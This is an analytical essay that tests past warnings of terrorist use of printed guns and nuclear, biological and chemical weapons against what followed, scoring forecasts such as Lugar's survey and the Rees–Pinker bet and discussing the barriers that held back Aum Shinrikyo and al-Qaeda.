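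Printed guns should matter more where ordinary guns are hard to get, and some evidence suggests they do. Australian police are finding more home-made guns, including some that are largely printed, according to SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot*. News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026) reports that New Zealand police seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026.

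However, a count of parts can exaggerate the danger. The same week, officers searched a house in Kaiapoi, near Christchurch, and found five printers and more than 300 firearms, parts and rounds of ammunition. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists only five fully operational printed guns among them. The police argued, reasonably, that the other weapons might have worked later. Still, the small number of working guns suggests that finishing a weapon remained a bottleneck even for what the police called a major operation.

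Judged strictly, the 2013 bulletin is too vague to score on the outcome scale, because it described what might happen and gave no date. If one reads it as a forecast that people would regularly commit crimes with printed guns within about five years, it rates as "arrived late", and so far on a small scale. The feared attacks with plastic guns that slip past metal detectors have not become a pattern, and the printed guns people have used in violence mostly contain metal.

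### When "early" becomes "wrong"

Before an Everytown summit in October 2025, campaigners and police officials warned that printed guns "could soon eclipse" ghost guns (Newsday, 2025). Like "not if, but when", the warning has no date, so no observation can show whether the forecast is early or wrong. This makes the view that the forecasts are early as hard to test as the sceptics' view.

Years without a breakthrough should at least make people who hold this view less confident. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking a forecast is equally likely to be early or wrong, and takes "early" to mean a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough each year. After ten years without one, the probability that the forecast is early should fall to about 26 per cent, and after twenty years to about 11 per cent.

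Obstacles that have shrunk can also grow again. Police recoveries of ghost guns made from the kits of one company, Polymer80, fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Everytown credits lawsuits and regulation, including its own campaign. It has an interest in that explanation, but the fall is large. Dynamite has a similar history. Hammes reports that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate, anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Another review of Cronin's book, in Small Wars Journal, adds that cooperation between European police and intelligence services was essential. Anyone who forecasts that misuse will keep growing must therefore also expect defenders to fail.

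A fair proponent of this view would therefore say in advance which obstacle is holding the misuse back and what would count as its removal. The obstacle might count as removed when a printed gun sells illegally for less than a stolen pistol, or when a beginner can make a reliable weapon without help from anyone experienced. The proponent would also say how much harm should follow and by what year.

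It is easy to make a testable forecast for printed guns. If growth continues at its 2020 to 2024 rate, the same 20 American cities will recover about 1,000 printed guns in 2026 and 3,300 in 2028. Someone who believes that the last important barrier is gone could predict at least 2,000 for 2028 and agree that a figure below 600 would prove that belief wrong.

Where there is no such series of figures, past delays suggest a rough deadline for a forecast to come true. It took 14 years for dynamite to be used to kill a tsar, eight for the AK-47 to leave Soviet control, and more than twenty for ransomware to become a large business. Criminals or rebels eventually adopted all three, so these cases cannot show how often a delay ends in adoption, but 25 years seems a generous limit for a technology already on the market. The fear that terrorists would regularly shoot down airliners with portable missiles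 is now about fifty years old, which is too old to count as early, so either it was wrong or officials prevented it.

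## The view that a quiet record says little about rare disasters

A tail risk is a very harmful event that is unlikely in any one year. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, thirty years will usually pass without it, and the same is true if the chance is 0.1 per cent. People who take this view therefore think a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence of how large a tail risk is.

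### Luck or competence

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked security experts how likely a nuclear attack was in the next ten years. No attack occurred in that time. In *Just You Wait!* (2016), Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, replied to an essay on why by Phil Torres (now Émile Torres), a philosopher who writes about threats to human survival. By Shermer's account, Torres thought the world had simply been lucky, as it had been during the Cold War. Shermer answered that doomsayers always say this when a prediction fails, and that any disaster becomes certain if they move the deadline far enough into the future.

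Shermer thought it more likely that nuclear material is hard to get, that the weapons are hard to build, that security agencies are good at their job or that terrorists are incompetent. He also objected that people do not behave randomly, as dice do. He argued that American and Soviet leaders reasoned their way out of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with little help from luck.

Shermer is right that the risk isn't fixed, since defenders learn and plotters give up. But a probability can describe uncertainty about what people will do, as it does when insurers price burglary cover. His explanations also don't rule out luck. If the police stop nine plots in ten, it is partly luck that nobody has tried the one they would miss. Torres's appeal to luck can explain a quiet period of any length, so it can't be tested without a numerical estimate of the risk.

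### What Lugar asked

Richard Lugar, a US senator who wanted more spending to stop the spread of dangerous weapons, sent his survey to 132 experts and received 85 replies. He asked about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", by anyone, so a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have counted. Shermer nevertheless describes the result as a 29.2 per cent chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion "on American soil" by 2015.

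The 79 experts who answered for the next ten years gave an average estimate of 29.2 per cent and a median of 20 per cent. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Shermer gives the range as 10 to 50 per cent, but only 62 per cent of the answers fell within it. On a separate question, 67 of 85 experts thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

Other writers have also misread the survey. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found 119 documents that cite it, of which 105 used it without criticising its methods, although Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll. In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce a headline from the environmental group Bellona Foundation that gave a 70 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade. Lugar's 70 per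 cent was an upper estimate, and it covered any attack, whether nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (a bomb that scatters radioactive material). Both mistakes make the experts look more alarmed about nuclear terrorism than they were.

The average may also be too high because some experts probably wrote "50" when they had no idea. Booker and colleagues noticed that answers bunched between 50 and 59 per cent. On the ten-year nuclear question, 13 experts were in that band and only one in each of the bands beside it. If all 13 wrote "50" for that reason, they contributed about 8 of the average's 29.2 percentage points.

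### Twenty-one quiet years

An average of 29.2 per cent means that the experts, taken together, thought a decade without a nuclear attack was more likely than not. Their five-year estimate was 16.4 per cent, which leaves about a five in six chance of no nuclear attack in that time. Yet after four quiet years, a writer in Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, thought that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

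One can work out how much the quiet since 2005 should count against the survey. If the risk is the same every year, a 29.2 per cent chance per decade is about 3.4 per cent a year:

- yearly chance of an attack: 1 − (1 − 0.292)^(1/10) ≈ 0.034
- chance of 21 years without one: (1 − 0.034)^21 ≈ 0.48

So even if the survey was right, the world had a 48 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear attack. A sceptic who puts the risk at 2 per cent per decade would put the chance of those 21 quiet years at 96 per cent. The quiet is therefore only about twice as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on the survey's (0.96 / 0.48).

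Someone undecided between the two estimates in 2005 should now give the sceptic's about a two-in-three chance of being right. Someone who favoured the survey's estimate by ten to one should still favour it by five to one. The quiet would have to last about 92 years, until 2097, before the person who began undecided should favour the sceptic's estimate by 20 to 1.

Booker and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They treated the spread of the experts' answers as a starting belief and updated it for a decade with no attack, which lowered the average only from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent. A second quiet decade would lower it to about 19 per cent by the same method. They meant the calculation as an illustration, because they doubted that the survey's answers were a good starting point.

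Torres's side can fairly say that the quiet record hasn't refuted the average expert's estimate, but the argument works only for low estimates. Four experts put the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100 per cent, and by 2015 they were wrong. If the probability were 75 per cent per decade, the chance of 21 years without an attack would be only 5 per cent.

Booker and colleagues go further, calling the experts' predictive ability poor and saying that most of their answers should have been below 10 per cent. That judgement is too harsh on the nuclear question. If the true risk had been 20 per cent per decade, a decade without an attack would still have been the most likely outcome, and it would have made the experts who said 2 per cent look wiser than those who said 20.

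A sceptic could also count from the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. The 81 years since then favour 2 per cent per decade over 29.2 per cent by about 14 to 1. But the experts already knew about the first sixty of those years when they answered. Many feared that the Soviet collapse had left weapons and material poorly guarded, and the years before the collapse can't be used to test that fear.

Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people. At the sceptic's rate of 2 per cent per decade, the average would be about 200 deaths a year, and at the survey's rate about 3,400. Governments should spend far more on the problem if the higher rate is right, but they shouldn't ignore it even at the lower one.

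### Bolder forecasts and shorter deadlines

A confident forecast with a short deadline is much easier to test. In the 2006 *Foreign Policy* survey, 79 per cent of the experts thought an attack on the scale of 9/11 was likely or certain in the United States by the end of 2011. *The National Interest* noted that more than three-quarters of the experts had worked in government. No such attack happened. If "certain" means 100 per cent, "likely" 70 and "unlikely" 20, their average Brier score is 0.44 (0.09 × 1² + 0.70 × 0.7² + 0.21 × 0.2²), where lower is better. They would have scored 0.25 if they had all said 50 per cent.

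An expert who meant 70 per cent gave the quiet that followed only a 30 per cent chance, while a sceptic who said 5 per cent gave it a 95 per cent chance. The result at this one deadline therefore favours the sceptic by about 3 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 21 years without a nuclear attack provide.

In December 2008 a US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. It warned that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. No nuclear attack or mass killing with germs followed, so the natural verdict is "not arrived". "More likely than not" means a probability above 50 per cent, so under that verdict the forecast's Brier score is above 0.25.

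Two parts of the forecast's wording make that verdict less secure. The forecast applied only if the world failed to act, and the commissioners could say that it did act. The term "weapon of mass destruction" can also cover much less destructive weapons than most readers would suppose. US criminal law counts an ordinary bomb as one, and prosecutors used that charge against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. The forecast came true by that definition in April 2013, though the commissioners clearly had something worse in mind.

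### A bet on a biological disaster

The astronomer Martin Rees first wrote about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002. He later offered a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. The Long Now Foundation, whose website hosts such bets, lists the stake as $400.

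*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), which the two men wrote together, explains why they disagreed. Rees compared biotechnology to a financial market, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gains. He thought rare, extreme events make up most of the risk, so steady progress can make people too confident. Pinker accepted that such disasters were not astronomically unlikely. But he argued that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ, and that the odds are against any specific, extreme event that has never happened before. His last point is a sensible rule for a short-term bet, but it would also have counted against every past disaster before it first happened.

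Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. Rees would win the bet against Pinker if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but lose if it had come naturally from animals. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the virus did come from a laboratory, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), the forecasting question they had agreed to use, resolved as "No", so Pinker won under that rule.

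Pinker did not think this settled the science. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) called the original wager "too-vague-to-settle", and he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. He had won the bet but thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees also leaned towards a leak. In January 2025, after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA based this on a new analysis of old intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. An earlier announcement would not have changed the result, because the CIA is not a health agency.

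Rees gave no probability. The equal stakes suggest he put it at 50 per cent or more, but he said he fervently hoped to lose, and the money was for charity, so his estimate may have been lower. A sceptic who had said 10 per cent would get a good score of 0.01 if the virus came from animals and a poor score of 0.81 if it came from a laboratory. The record of biological disasters may not be quiet, and perhaps nobody will ever know whether it is.

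| Forecast | Deadline | Stated chance | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, nuclear attack | 2010 | 16.4% | Not arrived | 0.03 |
| Same, ten years | 2015 | 29.2% | Not arrived | 0.09 |
| Same survey, major biological attack | 2015 | 32.6% | Not arrived | 0.11 |
| Same survey, major chemical attack | 2015 | 30.5% | Not arrived | 0.09 |
| Same survey, major radiological attack | 2015 | 39.8% | Not arrived | 0.16 |
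| 2006 survey, attack on the scale of 9/11 | End of 2011 | "Likely" or "certain" (79% of experts) | Not arrived | About 0.44, with the numbers assumed above |
| *World at Risk*, weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | "More likely than not" | Not arrived | Above 0.25 |
| Rees, biological disaster | Starting by end of 2020 | At least 50%, if the stakes are a guide | Not arrived under the agreed rule, but disputed | At least 0.25 under that rule |

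The scores for Lugar's survey are for the experts' average answers. Individual experts did worse, because the score penalizes extreme mistakes. On the ten-year nuclear question, four experts answered 100 per cent, and their answers alone add 0.05 to the group's average score.

### When many forecasts fail together

Every forecast in the table failed or is in dispute, and sceptics can add more. Mueller's collection includes a 1995 warning by Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, that without determined action Americans should expect nuclear terrorism by the end of the decade. In 2004 Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within ten years, and William Perry, a former defence secretary, saw an even chance of one within six. A long series of failed forecasts should make anyone doubt the forecasters, even though any single failure may be bad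 luck.

Not every forecast in the collection failed completely, though. In 2000 the White House official Richard Clarke recalled President Clinton saying that a chemical or biological attack in the United States was 100 per cent certain within ten years. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people.

The chances that several forecasts fail can be multiplied together only if the forecasts are independent. If ten experts each give a different, unrelated attack a 50 per cent chance, the chance that none of the ten happens is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). If all ten are forecasting the same attack, the chance that it does not happen is one in two. Perry and Allison made forecasts about the same event in overlapping years, so the same quiet years proved both wrong. Allison also answered Lugar's survey and later sat on the commission that wrote *World at Risk*,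 so those forecasts are not fully independent either.

Lugar's four kinds of attack are a better test because they are different events. Booker and colleagues found that none had happened by mid-2023, 18 years after the survey. If the four risks were independent, the survey's averages implied about a 5.5 per cent chance of 18 years without any such attack. A sceptic who put each risk at 2 per cent per decade would have put that chance at 86 per cent, so the quiet record favours the sceptic by about 16 to 1. But Lugar warned that the risks were not independent. Using his combined figure of 70 per cent per decade raises the chance of 18 quiet years to 11 per cent and reduces the sceptic's advantage to about 8 to 1. Nobody knows exactly how he arrived at 70 per cent, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce it from the answers. Still, the four questions together count considerably more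 against the experts' forecasts than the nuclear question alone.

Forecasts of different events can fail together because they share an assumption. Suppose five experts each forecast a different attack, and every attack depends on terrorists being able to buy what they need on the black market, which the experts think is 60 per cent likely. If terrorists can buy it, each attack has a five in six chance of happening, and if they can't, none will happen. Each expert therefore gives a 50 per cent chance. If the forecasts were independent, all five would fail 3 per cent of the time, but with the shared assumption they all fail about 40 per cent of the time.

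Five failures would then be strong evidence against the black-market assumption but weak evidence that the experts are bad at judging anything else. The example is realistic, because 63 of the 83 experts who answered Lugar's question about how terrorists would get a nuclear weapon or the material for one chose a black-market purchase, alone or with another route. Sceptics may be content with this conclusion, because they dispute such assumptions.

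Gregory Koblentz, an American scholar of biological weapons, has divided the experts on these attacks into optimists, such as Jenkins and Mueller, pessimists, such as Allison, and pragmatists, such as Hoffman. They draw very different conclusions from the same few cases. *Framing the Questions*, by the physicist James Scouras, likewise finds that analysts' estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely. Koblentz blames the disagreement on mental shortcuts that experts share with the public. A vivid attack makes another seem likely. A detailed story about a plot can seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. Other shortcuts lead people to underrate the danger, for example by treating what is unfamiliar as improbable. Either side can therefore accuse the other of bias without establishing how large the risk is.

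Failed plots and near misses are more useful evidence, because there should be more of them than successful attacks. If we leave governments aside and assume that terrorists fail in nine out of ten serious attempts to set off a nuclear weapon, the survey's rate of successful attacks implies about seven serious attempts since 2005. The chance of there being none would then be below one in a thousand, compared with about 65 per cent on the sceptic's figure. A reliable count of attempts could therefore distinguish between the two estimates far sooner than 2097.

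But one person can see a near miss as evidence that disaster came close, and another as evidence that the safeguards worked, as Torres and Shermer did with the Cold War. In a chapter on expert judgement of nuclear risk, Booker describes a "near-miss bias" that combines overconfidence with the habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind. Governments also keep some plots secret and exaggerate others. To make the count a fair test, analysts would have to agree on what makes an attempt serious before they looked at the cases.

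## What has held back nuclear and biological terrorism

There have been few serious attempts at biological terrorism. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, identifies only two efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or another airborne biological weapon. A Japanese cult was behind one in the 1990s, and whoever mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was behind the other. There is no public evidence that any terrorist group has come close to having a nuclear bomb.

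Nuclear and biological weapons may be too hard for terrorists to make, in which case attacks should remain rare until technology makes the weapons easier to produce. Alternatively, few terrorists may want them, and the danger depends on whether a group with unusual aims emerges. Or governments may have stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded, in which case attacks could become more common soon after governments lose interest.

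### A cult with money and time

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and about two dozen Japanese properties. Estimates of its wealth range from $300 million to more than $1 billion. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would prevent, then one that only they would survive. After the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, he said they should bring the apocalypse about.

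The cult spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons, mainly anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. In 1990 it released what it thought was the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice. Attacks with both agents in 1993 also harmed nobody. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either agent.

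The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from the two attacks at 20. Counts for Tokyo alone differ. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while a glossary published with Bleek's article gives 12 dead and 1,039 injured. Either Tokyo death toll is far below the 86 deaths one man caused with a lorry in Nice.

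For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, the former US navy secretary who led the study, explained at its launch why the cult's chemists had succeeded and its biologists had failed. He said that someone with the right training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of the cult's biological work had studied viruses, but anthrax and botulinum toxin both come from bacteria.

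The cult was also badly run. About a dozen leaders did much of the criminal work themselves, which helped keep it secret, but they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They were also easily frightened. After the police arrested three of them over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not return to biological work until 1992. Yet the police were mostly, in the study's words, "remarkably lax". In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack.

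Aum Shinrikyo badly wanted to kill large numbers of people and the police rarely interfered, so the difficulty of biological weapons is the best explanation for its failure with them. Its leader, Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek argues that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, several others would probably have done so. But he also blames its bungling, which another group might not repeat.

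Danzig found the case less reassuring, because the cult kept returning to biological weapons after each failure. He compared the threat from cults to Russian roulette, because most of their bizarre ideas come to nothing but one eventually proves dangerous.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons too. Before the September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had lost his job in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have material for a bomb, and Mahmood showed him a sketch of one. The material was very probably radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons, but the nuclear claim was almost certainly false.

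Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, gives most of the credit for stopping al-Qaeda to the campaign that killed or captured most of its leaders and destroyed its camps in Afghanistan. The files American commandos took from bin Laden's house when they killed him in 2011 partly support this. Mueller and Stewart report that al-Qaeda's members were by then mostly dodging drone strikes and complaining about a lack of money. They could not have run a weapons laboratory under those conditions. But al-Qaeda had years of relative safety before 2001, and it had only a sketch and some waste to show for its nuclear effort. On the public evidence, the campaign did not interrupt an effort that was close to success, though it may have prevented success in the distant future.

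Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off a series of crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Only the explosions killed people, not the chlorine, according to Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers. The branch later became the Islamic State, which had about 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed a population larger than New York City's. It made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only in a weak form.

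Most terrorists seem to have no interest in nuclear or biological weapons. Of the fifty American cases that Mueller and Stewart summarise, only two mention a nuclear or radioactive weapon, and none mentions germs. In one, an American with links to al-Qaeda had discussed a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. In the other, a man who drove into people on a university campus had first hoped to join the air force so that he could drop a nuclear bomb on Washington.

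### An attack from inside the laboratory

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. They began to arrive within weeks of the September attacks and contained phrases such as "Death to America", so they seemed to confirm that foreign terrorists had biological weapons. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who researched biological weapons, had sent them and had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial.

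If the FBI was right, the sender of the anthrax letters already had the training, equipment and access that Aum Shinrikyo spent years failing to acquire. This supports the view that skill is the main barrier, but that barrier does not stop people who already have the skill. The United States responded to the letters partly by paying for more research on dangerous germs, which gave more people that skill. The small number of deaths is weak evidence of what an expert could do, since nobody knows whether the sender wanted to kill many people. Still, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did.

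*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that a terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would cause a "mass casualty event" within five or ten years. For biological weapons, that forecast is rated "not arrived". A looser forecast, that terrorists would get hold of deadly germs and kill people with them, is rated "arrived in another form" because the person who did so was apparently a scientist in the government's own defence programme.

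### Why even governments struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that germs, equipment and published instructions are easier to get than tacit knowledge.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws her best evidence from the Soviet weapons program. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent detailed instructions and samples to factories elsewhere. The factories employed professionals, but they could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the anthrax weapon took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to the new site. Some of the necessary knowledge was spread across whole teams, so it was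 lost when a team broke up. Anyone who recruited one Soviet scientist would have got only part of the laboratory's knowledge.

Bad management made the problem worse. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published debate about the book, describes how rivalry, shortages and fear led Soviet staff to fake results. Corruption, nepotism and threats of violence had similar effects in Iraq. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors, and both countries broke it. The treaty still forced them to work in secret, which made it harder for their scientists to learn from one another.

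The book's figures for five programmes suggest how little the money bought:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but little from two decades of work on engineered germs |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
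| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Nothing that worked |

One could draw the opposite lesson from the Soviet Union, which made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite the secrecy. Alex Spelling, one of the reviewers, notes that judging the Soviet and American programmes differently might challenge the claim that they made little progress. Much depends on what counts as success, which for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is only a weapon that can cause mass casualties. By that standard the 2001 anthrax letters failed, although they killed five people and frightened a government.

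She doesn't claim the obstacles are permanent. Another reviewer asked why governments shouldn't let their enemies waste money on weapons that are so hard to make. Her reply, printed with the reviews by Eden and colleagues, was that such weapons are "not unfeasible", and that what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

### Buying the skill

Her opponents think biotechnology is turning this craft into services that customers can buy. Companies already make DNA to order, and machines do laboratory work that once needed skilled people. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI models can also replace knowledge that once took decades of experience, and that together with commercial manufacturing they can turn a digital design into a physical product. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments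 that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian extremist, evidently Anders Behring Breivik, who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone. However, he learned chemistry, which Danzig also considers the easier subject for terrorists. Breivik's manifesto also recommended anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any or could have produced it. He may never have tried, so nobody knows whether he would have failed.

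Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made the same prediction about every new biological technology since the 1980s. She argues that advice from an AI model is still a set of written instructions, and that a beginner can't tell when it is wrong. She also complains that most warnings are about designing a germ, which is only the first of many stages. In August 2026, for example, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. That is a remarkable advance in design, but experts in a well-equipped laboratory turned the designs into viruses.

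Her point about bad advice is getting weaker. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. Trials that give beginners an AI model and a laboratory task are a better test of her claim than either those results or the Soviet record, because they measure whether people can do the work with AI's help. If Bleek is right that Aum Shinrikyo faced several successive obstacles, a tool that removed only one would not have saved its programme. Services that covered most of the stages would be far more dangerous.

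Buying a service is also risky for the buyer, because the company can refuse the order or call the police. Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators would trace its purchases. Outsourcing therefore makes a lack of skill less of an obstacle and prevention more important, provided that companies check their customers.

### The scarce ingredient of a nuclear bomb

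A nuclear explosion requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material. Making either takes large, specialised plants, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material, buy it or receive it from a government. This also limits the number of places governments have to guard. Dangerous germs exist in nature and in many laboratories, so the main barriers to a biological weapon come after obtaining the germ, whereas the main barrier to a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material.

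According to Allison, the number of states with weapons-usable material fell from 52 when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 to 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Since 2004, more than fifty civilian reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium have closed or switched to fuel unsuitable for weapons. Ukraine gave up the last of its material in 2012. It had held enough for 15 bombs, some of it in Sevastopol, the Crimean port that Russia seized two years later.

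Finished weapons were also a worry in 1991, when Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. The United States paid to have the weapons outside Russia returned or destroyed, and according to Allison, nobody had found a loose one 25 years later. The claim that prevention worked is unusually credible here because officials can list which weapons and material they removed, and from where.

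The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps a database of lost, stolen and smuggled material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) summarises the figures for 1993 to 2025:

- Governments reported 4,626 incidents, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use.
- About 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and such incidents are becoming rarer.
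- Most seizures of material that might be usable in weapons were of a few grams. The last seizure measured in kilograms was in 1994.

Most of the traffickers were poorly prepared opportunists who wanted money, although a few recent cases looked more professional. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents.

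These figures offer limited reassurance because the database depends on what governments choose to report, and only 34 of its 145 member states reported anything in 2025. It omits undetected thefts, and the IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993. More than half happened during transport, and in 59 per cent of those cases the material is still missing.

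Most stolen radioactive material comes from hospitals and industry. It could be used in a dirty bomb, but it can't produce a nuclear explosion. Allison calls a dirty bomb "simply a matter of when, not if", a forecast too vague to score.

### Allison's bets and Mueller's odds

In 2004 Allison forecast a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, assuming that governments took no significant new preventive action. He bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world by the end of 2014, and lost. In a 2018 article he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, but none occurred. Both forecasts rate as "not arrived". At 51 per cent, each has a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

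Allison could excuse the failure of his first forecast by pointing out that governments took the kind of action he had called for. His second forecast is a fairer test because he made it after reviewing that action. He concluded that new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of most American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security in 2014, had cancelled out the gains. He therefore can't use that action to explain a second decade without the attack he forecast.

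He also argued that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to prove his estimate wrong. That is somewhat too generous to his estimate. A decade without an attack is twice as likely under a sceptic's estimate of 2 per cent per decade as under his (0.98 / 0.49). After two decades the ratio is 4 to 1, and it would reach 20 to 1 in about 2048 if there were still no attack.

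John Mueller, the sceptic whose collection of failed warnings includes Allison's, thinks the chance of terrorists getting a bomb is "vanishingly small". In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison also attributes to Mueller the claims that analysts have exaggerated al-Qaeda's nuclear ambitions and that an "atomic obsession" has led governments into harmful policies. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), Mueller argues that a plot must succeed at every step, from getting the material to setting off the bomb, and arrives at odds as low as one in three billion.

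Multiplying the chances of many steps easily produces very low odds. If a plot has 20 steps and a one in three chance at each, its overall chance of success is about one in 3.5 billion. But the result depends almost entirely on the guess for each step. At one in two it is about one in a million, and at nine in ten it is 12 per cent. The steps also aren't independent, since a government that sold terrorists the material would remove several of them at once. Allison worries most about North Korea, which helped Syria build a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

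Allison and Mueller agree on more than one would expect from their estimates. Allison concedes that terrorists have mostly been "technically challenged" and calls organisation their Achilles' heel. He also argues that it hardly matters whether the odds are 51 per cent or 15 per cent, because the damage would be so great and prevention is cheap. His argument holds for those two figures. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the average toll per decade is 51,000 at 51 per cent and 15,000 at 15 per cent. But at Mueller's odds the average is less than one death, and even cheap prevention is hard to justify. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, and the absence of such an attack so far fits a chance of 1 or 2 per cent per decade about as well as it fits Mueller's figure.

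### Which explanation fits

Most groups never try because they aren't interested. Hardly any of the international incidents Bruce Hoffman counted showed signs of a plot with such weapons, which supports the same conclusion as the fifty American cases. But interest depends partly on difficulty. A group that ignores anthrax because bombs are easier might reconsider if anthrax became easy too, so the lack of interest may not last.

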